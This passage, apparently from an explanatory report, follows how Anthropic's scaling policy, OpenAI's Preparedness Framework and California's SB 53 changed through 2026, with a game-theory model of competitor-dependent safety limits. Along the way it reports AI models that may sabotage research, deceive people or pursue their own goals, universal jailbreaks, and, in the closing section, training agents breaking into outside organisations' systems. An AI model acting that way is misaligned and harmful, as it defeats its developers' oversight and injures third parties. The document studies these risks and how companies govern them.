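| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided | Make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; release only if expert red teaming finds no serious danger |
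| ASL-4 | To be defined later | To be defined later |

Anthropic rated Claude 2, its best model at the time, ASL-2. It promised to stop training more powerful models or delay their release if its models became more capable faster than it could build the safeguards for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to the models they already had.

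A pause only helps if it comes early enough, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability without improved training methods. It would test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed for the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the level at which a dangerous ability would appear. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger at one test and reach about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. With no margin, a model just short of the dangerous level at one test could reach almost four times that level before the next.

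Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 should involve, and wrote that it was "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore promised several times, in slightly different words, to define each level before needing it. In one place it committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Elsewhere it made a stricter promise to define ASL-4 capabilities, and have tests for their warning signs, before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests.

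The order matters because a company can set a limit more honestly before it has an expensive model that might exceed it. Also, without a test for ASL-4, a developer could train a model beyond ASL-3 without knowing it.

Under version 1.0's one explicit exception, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But the policy said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own models to be dangerous.

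### Version 2.0: more flexibility

Anthropic made its largest revision on October 15, 2024, and publicised it. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company was keeping its core commitment not to train or deploy models without measures that kept risks acceptable, but much of the policy's detail changed.

In version 1.0, an ASL could mean either a kind of model or a set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used the term only for safeguards and set separate capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needed. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A new one covered models that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

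Several rules became looser:

- Routine full tests could be six months apart instead of three, unless effective compute had grown fourfold sooner.
- The sixfold margin became an aspiration, because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.
- A model that could carry out early steps towards copying itself would no longer automatically need ASL-3 safeguards. It would prompt further tests and faster preparation.
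- If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.

Anthropic also stopped setting its tests in advance and having the board approve them. Instead, staff would write a report arguing that a model was far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether to accept it. Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Accepting or rejecting the report is the most important decision, even if it is the chief executive's only role, as one participant in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on LessWrong, understood it to be. A written argument also leaves an executive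 more room for judgement than a fixed cutoff score.

Some of the additions made the policy stricter. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of whether it had followed its procedures roughly once a year, and to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. It expected meeting the ASL-3 security standard to take 5–10% of its employees.

Anthropic appended a changelog of what it considered the most notable changes, but omitted two important ones. First, the company still promised to define the thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards, but it now had to check a model against them before deploying it, rather than before training it further. Second, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to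 the risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. This exception was much broader than the emergency clause and close to the excuse that version 1.0 had ruled out.

### The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and listed four ways in which it had not fully met the requirements. Besides the round of tests that finished three days late, it had:

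- replaced the example tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done;
- left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests;
- failed, in one field, to design its tests around the sixfold margin, and relied on observation and rough predictions.

The missing elicitation techniques were probably the most serious of these. One was best-of-N, which counts the best of several attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). Someone who steals a model can try as often as they like, so a test with one attempt can badly underestimate the danger. Anthropic said it had recorded the gaps in an internal report and thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models.

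Few developers have audited themselves in public like this. In three of the four cases, Anthropic loosened or clarified the rule it had missed. In the fourth, which concerned elicitation, it mainly changed its practice by tracking such gaps systematically. Anthropic concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better.

Some flexibility was reasonable, since Anthropic wrote version 1.0 before anyone had run a policy like it. But a safety policy gives outsiders little assurance if the company relaxes it whenever compliance is inconvenient.

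### Version 2.1: the ASL-4 promise goes

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic added a threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, for example by enabling a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to approach the work of a world-class bioweapons team. It also split the AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered models that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

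The split lowered the security Anthropic expected to need for the automated researcher. Version 2.0 had required at least ASL-3 security for either ability, and Anthropic expected to need security strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. After the split, it required that stronger security only for AI R&D-5. A model at AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

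Anthropic also abandoned its promise to define each level in advance, writing in the changelog on the document's last page that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It said that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into neat levels, so grouping them that way added needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Under the new commitment, a review of every threshold could catch a danger that a fixed sequence of levels would miss, because cyberattacks and biological weapons may become possible at quite different times. But Anthropic could now carry out the review while it upgraded its safeguards, when it would probably already have the dangerous model and want to release it.

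### The dispute over ASL-4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4, despite its 2023 promise to do so.

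A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, version 2.0, which had changed how the levels worked. The answer was incomplete because version 2.0 still contained a form of the promise. The spokesperson also disagreed that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, since the board had to approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

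After publication, Anthropic told Lovely that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this to the article and noted that the original promise had also covered the warning-sign tests, which the policy did not describe. An Anthropic employee called the charge false in an online discussion, saying the company had tested Opus 4 against CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 before release and published the results in its system card. (The second example was a poor one, because AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security. But a model that cannot replace a junior researcher is very unlikely to meet the higher threshold, AI R&D-5.)

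The two sides were partly talking about different things:

- *Thresholds.* Anthropic had published them seven weeks before the release. On this point the original charge was wrong.
- *Tests.* Anthropic had tests by the time it released the model. It does not appear to have said whether it had them before it continued training the model past the ASL-3 warning signs, as version 1.0 required.
- *Safeguards.* Anthropic had not said what ASL-4 protection would consist of. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, left this to "a future update". Version 1.0 had promised ASL-4 tests much more explicitly than ASL-4 safeguards, so whether this fell short depends on what "define ASL-4" meant.

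Neither side emphasized the October 2024 change of deadline, although it probably mattered most for Opus 4. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to publish ASL-4 thresholds and check the model against them before deployment, and it appears to have done both. If so, it met the promise as it stood from October 2024 to March 2025. It may not have met the 2023 promise, but that had been replaced seven months before the deployment. Anthropic's conduct is better described as weakening a safeguard than as breaking a promise, and most of the weakening came from a change that Anthropic did not list.

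Lovely also corrected the article's account of how Anthropic had disclosed the change. Anthropic did not mention the dropped promise in its online log of updates, but did in a redline linked from the same page. The company lists a redline for version 2.2 but none for version 2.1, where the change happened. Lovely therefore presumably meant a comparison of 2.1 with 2.2, in which the dropped promise would appear only as part of the older history. A reader of the article pointed to the more obvious place, the changelog at the end of version 2.1.

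### Version 2.2: staff with access to the weights

The second dispute was about a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most people who might try to steal a model's weights, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and its own employees. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic promised to control "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

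On May 14, 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that the standard did not have to stop. The standard would now cover only "basic" insider risk, from people with no access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic classed anyone who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, as a "sophisticated" insider, whom the standard no longer covered. The term is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill.

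Anthropic gave a reason for each danger that the standard was meant to address. Its main worry about biological weapons was that many people might use an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft of the model's weights, which it said few employees could carry out. With automated AI research, its main worry was that the model itself would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

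Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed both the size of the change and the reasons for it. Anthropic had not explained what "systems that process model weights" included or how many people could access them. Greenblatt thought that if the phrase covered any use of the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, a large share of the technical staff might have access. The standard still required protection against criminal gangs. Outside hackers often take over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own engineers from copying the weights may also struggle to stop a gang that has stolen an engineer's login.

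Greenblatt also thought Anthropic was defining the danger too narrowly. A thief might steal a model for its commercial value, and it could then spread to people who wanted a weapon. A model able to automate AI research would be very valuable to a less careful developer, and ASL-3 security would have to protect it until it was capable enough to need ASL-4. He was more sympathetic to Anthropic's argument about biological weapons and conceded that weak security was defensible for that threshold. His objection is stronger for automated research, where Anthropic addresses sabotage by the model but hardly considers what a competitor or a hostile state could do with a stolen copy.

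### Whether Anthropic had broken the old rule

Greenblatt's more serious suggestion was that Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy before it changed the footnote. The argument has four steps:

1. Once Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed an ASL-3 threshold, the policy required ASL-3 security or interim measures that were just as good.
2. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, and had presumably reached that conclusion before May 14, since the release was only eight days later.
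3. If its security had already met the old standard, it would have had little reason to lower the standard just then.
4. Its security may therefore have met only the new standard, which would put it in breach from the day of its conclusion about Opus 4 until May 14.

Greenblatt did not claim to have proved this, and offered several innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep up. It might have found a weakness in a late security assessment that was not required, and addressed it with temporary measures until the policy changed. It could also have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 after May 14. Greenblatt thought this last possibility unlikely, and also bad if the company had delayed the decision until the standard was lower.

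Anthropic's lawyers and security staff might instead have rewritten the footnote because they thought the company's security already complied and wanted the wording to be clear about that. The old footnote required control of "most" insider risk, which left it unclear whether that included a trusted engineer with access to the weights. Anthropic was about to rely on the standard for the first time, so they would have been reading the footnote closely that month. A company in breach and a company checking its wording before a launch would both be likely to make a change at about this time, so the timing justifies asking whether there was a breach but is weak evidence of one.

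Anthropic's own procedures should have produced records that could settle the matter:

- The report on Opus 4's capabilities, and the date on which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer acted on it, would show when the duty to have ASL-3 security began.
- The safeguards report would show which version of the footnote Anthropic had measured its security against, and whether the security had passed.
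- If Anthropic relied on interim measures, it had to share the plan with the board and the trust. A plan dated before May 14 that covered staff with access to the weights would support Greenblatt's first innocent explanation.
- Early drafts of version 2.2 would show when someone first proposed the change and why. A draft from January would look much better than one written the week after a failed security review.

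Whether the change was minor also depends on how many employees had access or could request it. Anthropic's description was fair if the number was 20, but not if it was several hundred. These details would be of little use to a thief, and the company could show the more sensitive records to the outside reviewer it had promised to hire. It does not appear to have published the dates or the number.

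Greenblatt did not think Opus 4 was very dangerous, and considered a short period of weaker security "not that big of a deal" in practice. He was more concerned that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's word that it had complied, and would have to do so again with more dangerous models. He also credited the company with logging its changes and said that other developers had made weaker security commitments.

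### How quiet the changes were

Lovely and Greenblatt both used the word "quietly". Anthropic published the text of every revision, so the accusation can only be about how easily a reader could have noticed and understood a change.

| Change | Did Anthropic flag it? | Did it explain it? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0: full tests every six months | Yes, in the log and the changelog | Yes | Just after it missed the old deadline |
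| 2.0: ASL-4 check due before deployment, not further training | No | No | Seven months before Opus 4 |
| 2.0: exception for reckless competitors | No, only in a footnote | Yes, in the footnote | No immediate use |
| 2.1: no promise to define the next level in advance | In the changelog, but not in the log | Yes, briefly | Seven weeks before Opus 4 |
| 2.1: ASL-3 security enough for an automated researcher | Only as "additional detail" on safeguards | No | No immediate use |
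| 2.2: staff with access to weights excluded | Yes, in both, as a "minor" revision | Yes | Eight days before Opus 4 |

"Quietly" fairly describes the change to the ASL-4 deadline in version 2.0, which a reader could find only by comparing two long documents that differ on almost every page. The word is partly accurate for version 2.1. Anthropic stated plainly in the changelog that it was dropping the promise, but people who read only the log would have learned that it had made "minor updates" and adopted a new commitment, not that it had dropped an old one.

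The word fits the insider change least well, even though it drew the most suspicion. Anthropic announced the change in the log, supplied a redline and gave its reasons. The problems were the date and the label "minor", which readers could not check without knowing how many people had access.

Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by applying a loosened rule only to models it had not yet begun to test. Opus 4 would then have had to meet the older insider standard, or the company would have had to announce an exception.

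## Safety limits that now depend on what competitors do

Anthropic revised its safety policy in 2024 and 2025 but retained its central promise not to train or release a model without safeguards that held the risk to an acceptable level. It withdrew that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, on February 24, 2026. Some of its strictest remaining commitments now apply only if its competitors are careful or far behind. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself an exception that lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless.

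### What Anthropic gave up

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It intends to promote the industry measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

If a model could significantly help a team of experts make a biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends much stricter safeguards for the industry, which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past. This would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights.

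Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a competitor was reckless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic gave up protections it had not yet built, for models it did not yet have, and did not lower any existing ones.

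Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic conceded that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached this point. Two weeks later it dropped the requirement, though its new risk reports may include some of what the written case would have covered.

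### The commitments tied to competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations in which what Anthropic must do depends on what its competitors do. Two involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
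| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has catastrophic risk contained | To match or exceed their overall level of protection | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix does not require a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, or when Anthropic cannot tell how careful a competitor is. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. Because the appendix requires a delay only when there is clear or strong evidence, Anthropic can usually carry on when it is unsure.

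### Public goals and risk reports

Anthropic offered more information in place of the promise to pause. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that the company calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower any just because it cannot meet them.

Anthropic has met several of these goals. By April 2026 it had launched ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October it met a harder goal, almost three months early. This was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic compared an automated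 system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The target was not trivial, since in February the company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a risk report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to a danger that others already pose, the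 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers need to judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they get a nearly complete report and 30 days to comment. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. Williams and Freund complain that under these narrow conditions Anthropic will mostly be assessing its own work. They wanted it to promise a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, which would have cost relatively little.

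### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.2, in April, gave the trust new powers over outside review. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, appears to be the latest.

Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research, which matters more than the others because it also defines "highly capable". In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that researchers became twice as productive or that AI improved twice as fast. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second meaning, which is harder to meet because twice the effort rarely produces twice the progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate means fitting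 two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. For example, if AI's help keeps progress at ninefold a year when it would otherwise have fallen to threefold, AI has doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But the threshold has not been crossed unless the models could also replace the research staff.

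Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and in this example progress might continue at its old pace. But the cause of the slowdown, such as a chip shortage, could end quickly, and progress would then speed up when Anthropic had the least time to prepare.

Version 3.3 made one part of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons harder to meet and another part easier. A model now has to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to help a team significantly. But the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, rather than far worse.

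Some of the smaller changes weakened internal checks. In February, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each risk report. By version 3.4, it promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. The policy's changelog lists a change in version 3.1 to how the company uses this feedback, but Anthropic's public updates page described two other changes and some small edits for style and clarity. Anthropic had also promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff with regular clearance, but version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely. That is reasonable, but in February it had cited sharing the reports with all these staff as a safeguard against excessive redaction.

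### Whether the old promise ever bound anyone

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine in February that stopping model training would not have helped anyone. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it removed the promise before any model had triggered it.

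Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had a more practical reason. According to Williams and Freund, he said the ASL-3 protections had taken a lot of effort. He argued that the highest level of security on RAND's scale was not yet possible, so a company that promised to pause until it had such security might have to stop for years.

The rewrite set off a long argument online. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to the mast. Others said people had made career decisions because of the promise. These critics argued that a commitment a company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient is only a description of its current intentions.

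Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that his earlier writing had allowed for escape clauses. Other defenders said such policies were always meant to lead to regulation. They now thought strong regulation unlikely, so the company was relying on transparency instead.

The critics are right that the promise gave no lasting guarantee. Anthropic's board can approve a looser policy after consulting the trust, and the company need only publish it by the day it takes effect. But the promise did bind the company to some extent. Anthropic did a great deal of expensive work to meet the ASL-3 standard, largely because of the old policy. The promise never led to a pause, because the company never reached the point where it would have had to. Requiring a delay of, say, six months before any loosening took effect would have made the commitment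 stronger while still allowing changes.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but later decided that a company should be honest about its limits rather than leave in place a promise it would not follow. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They also pointed out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

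### OpenAI's exception

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

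The clause makes sense in some cases. If anyone can already download a model that gives detailed help with a weapon, refusing the same help to paying customers protects almost nobody. OpenAI's promise to announce any change is also valuable, because the announcement would alert the public to the competitor's conduct as well as OpenAI's.

However, OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. The conditions also allow safeguards to weaken gradually. Suppose every developer has the same clause and one careless company cuts its safeguards from 100 to 60 on some scale. A second company could drop to 65 and truthfully call itself more protective. A third could then drop to 70 and cite two competitors with weaker safeguards. Each could argue that it had added little to the overall risk, but the least careful company would effectively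 have set the standard for all of them.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. For Astra, its first Critical model, it strengthened its safeguards.

### How OpenAI handled a Critical model

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient.

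On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, the highest rating in its framework. It confirmed the rating 25 days later and began releasing the model within days. The rating therefore delayed the release by about a month and led to more work on safeguards, but did not prevent the release.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI followed the rule about halting development. The duty to halt could have begun on August 7 or not until September 1. One large training run was on hold in mid-August, but the reason may have been the Hugging Face breach rather than the rating. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date it settled its standard for Critical safeguards and listing the training it did on Astra before then.

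Anthropic had warned that developers have an incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold that brings burdensome requirements. This case is partly reassuring, because OpenAI publicly made such a declaration about a model it wanted to sell. But it did so when the release was nearly ready. A company can leave a model in the "possibly Critical" category until its safeguards are finished, then confirm the rating with little extra burden. Treating a model as Critical from the first serious suspicion would remove that option.

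### Two companies and one limit

A simple example shows why limits that depend on competitors can hold or collapse. Companies A and B each decide whether to keep or drop a safety limit. Each number is a company's estimate of how well it will do, counting both its sales and the risk of a disaster. A's estimate is listed first.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
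| **A drops the limit** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by keeping the limit if B keeps it (4 against 3) and by dropping it if B drops it (2 against 0). The same is true for B. Both keeping the limit and both dropping it are therefore stable outcomes, because neither company gains by changing course alone. The companies can be stuck with 2 each even though both would prefer 4.

A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will keep the limit with probability p, keeping it is worth 4p to A on average, and dropping it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. A should keep the limit only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is above two-thirds. If A puts the chance at 60%, it will drop the limit even if B was going to keep it.

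Verification can change A's decision. Suppose an outside evaluator who is right 90% of the time inspects B and reports that B is keeping the limit. A's estimate that B is doing so rises from 60% to about 93% (0.54 divided by 0.58), and A keeps the limit too. Verification matters even more with several competitors. If five companies are each 90% likely to keep a limit and decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is only about 59%. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about every one of them, so a single secretive company could prevent the commitment from applying.

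Now suppose that a company could gain 5 by secretly dropping the limit while the other keeps it. Without inspections, both companies will drop the limit, because cheating yields more than cooperating. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and the other company then drops the limit too, the expected gain from cheating is 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q. That is less than the 4 from cooperating when q is above one-third. In this example, even fairly unreliable inspections are enough to deter cheating if the other company responds quickly.

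A unilateral pause helps if the competitor would rather pause too than continue alone. With the payoffs in the table, if A visibly commits to the limit first, B does best by keeping it too, and each one's payoff rises from 2 to 4. If B would get 5 by continuing, it will continue even if A pauses.

The table covers only the companies' interests, so a pause could still make the world safer even if it persuaded no one else to pause. Suppose A has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and B, which is less careful, has an 8% chance. If the risks are independent, the total is about 9.8%, and it falls to 8% if A stops. Anthropic argues that B would become more dangerous without a careful competitor, perhaps because it would face less pressure to match A's safeguards. In this example, A's pause would do harm only if it raised B's risk above about 9.8%. That is possible, but Anthropic has not published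 an estimate of how much B's risk would rise. The pause would do nothing if criminals could get everything from B's model that they would have got from A's.

### A legal duty to follow the framework

California's SB 53 gives outsiders one means of enforcement, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI announced 110,000 times that amount, $110 billion, in new investment in 2026. The fine alone would therefore hardly change the calculation in the example above, though a finding that a company had broken the law might have more effect.

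The first prominent dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's own framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI's tests and Safety Advisory Group indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

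Critics answered that the wording was clear and that OpenAI's tests could not rule out this degree of autonomy. If they are right, OpenAI broke a promise that was by then legally binding. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI had left a central safeguard unclear. It could have clarified the rule before the release, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. No enforcement action appears to be public.

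The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. It may not cover their best-known promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. An employee who reports a breach of the scaling policy may not be reporting a breach of SB 53, unless the compliance framework contains the same rule.

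### Anthropic's policy in November 2026

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy shortly before its shares began trading. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

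The subject of that criticism suggests that Anthropic had activated its measures for automated AI research, though a second-hand summary is weak evidence of the details. If so, the company would have to complete its most ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically and publish the findings. It would have to pause only if it was clearly in the lead or all its competitors had strong safeguards. The 2023 policy would have required it to stop if it crossed a threshold like this without adequate protection.

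The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, released the day before the listing. *AISN #86*, the group's own newsletter, reports more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatures show that concern was widespread, but few signatories can have seen Anthropic's internal evidence.

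Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next large training run. The appendix on competitors probably did not require the delay, since he says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had clarified in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it saw fit, and it now did so without waiting for anyone else. This counts against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. But the company chose whether to delay, for how long, and under what conditions the delay would end.

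### Proposals for a legal speed limit

If companies cannot trust one another to slow down, a law could make them all do it. Amodei has moved towards this position in stages. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he proposed compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he went further and called for developers to make models more capable at a slower pace, so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

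The November essay outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier development overall. Amodei still considered a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no test for reaching that conclusion.

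The evaluators and audits would provide the verification that the two-company example lacks. The speed limit would make all the companies wait, so none would fall behind by waiting. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose its place among the leaders, which may explain why Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. If Anthropic thinks the longer wait is right, the gap also shows how much safety it is prepared to give up for competitive reasons.

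Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a leading company's good practices to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic also speeds up the race towards superintelligence by staying in front. If its best practices are still badly inadequate, as he believes, getting everyone to copy them does not justify speeding up the race. Amodei acknowledges the tension and argues that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety.

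Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Anthropic had earlier seemed less firm about leaving states that freedom. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. The wording of any bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

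Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the proposals did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. A US law could not provide that much time without an international agreement. He would have the US unilaterally pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. No court could enforce a joint slowdown, so each country would need a way to check what the other was training.

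## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

Limits on training and release depend on a developer's ability to keep an unreleased model inside its own systems. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during training or testing. In the largest case, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on a single company. In Anthropic's four known cases, the agents worked alone. The company took at least six months to discover the earliest of these.

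### Why developers test agents without the usual safeguards

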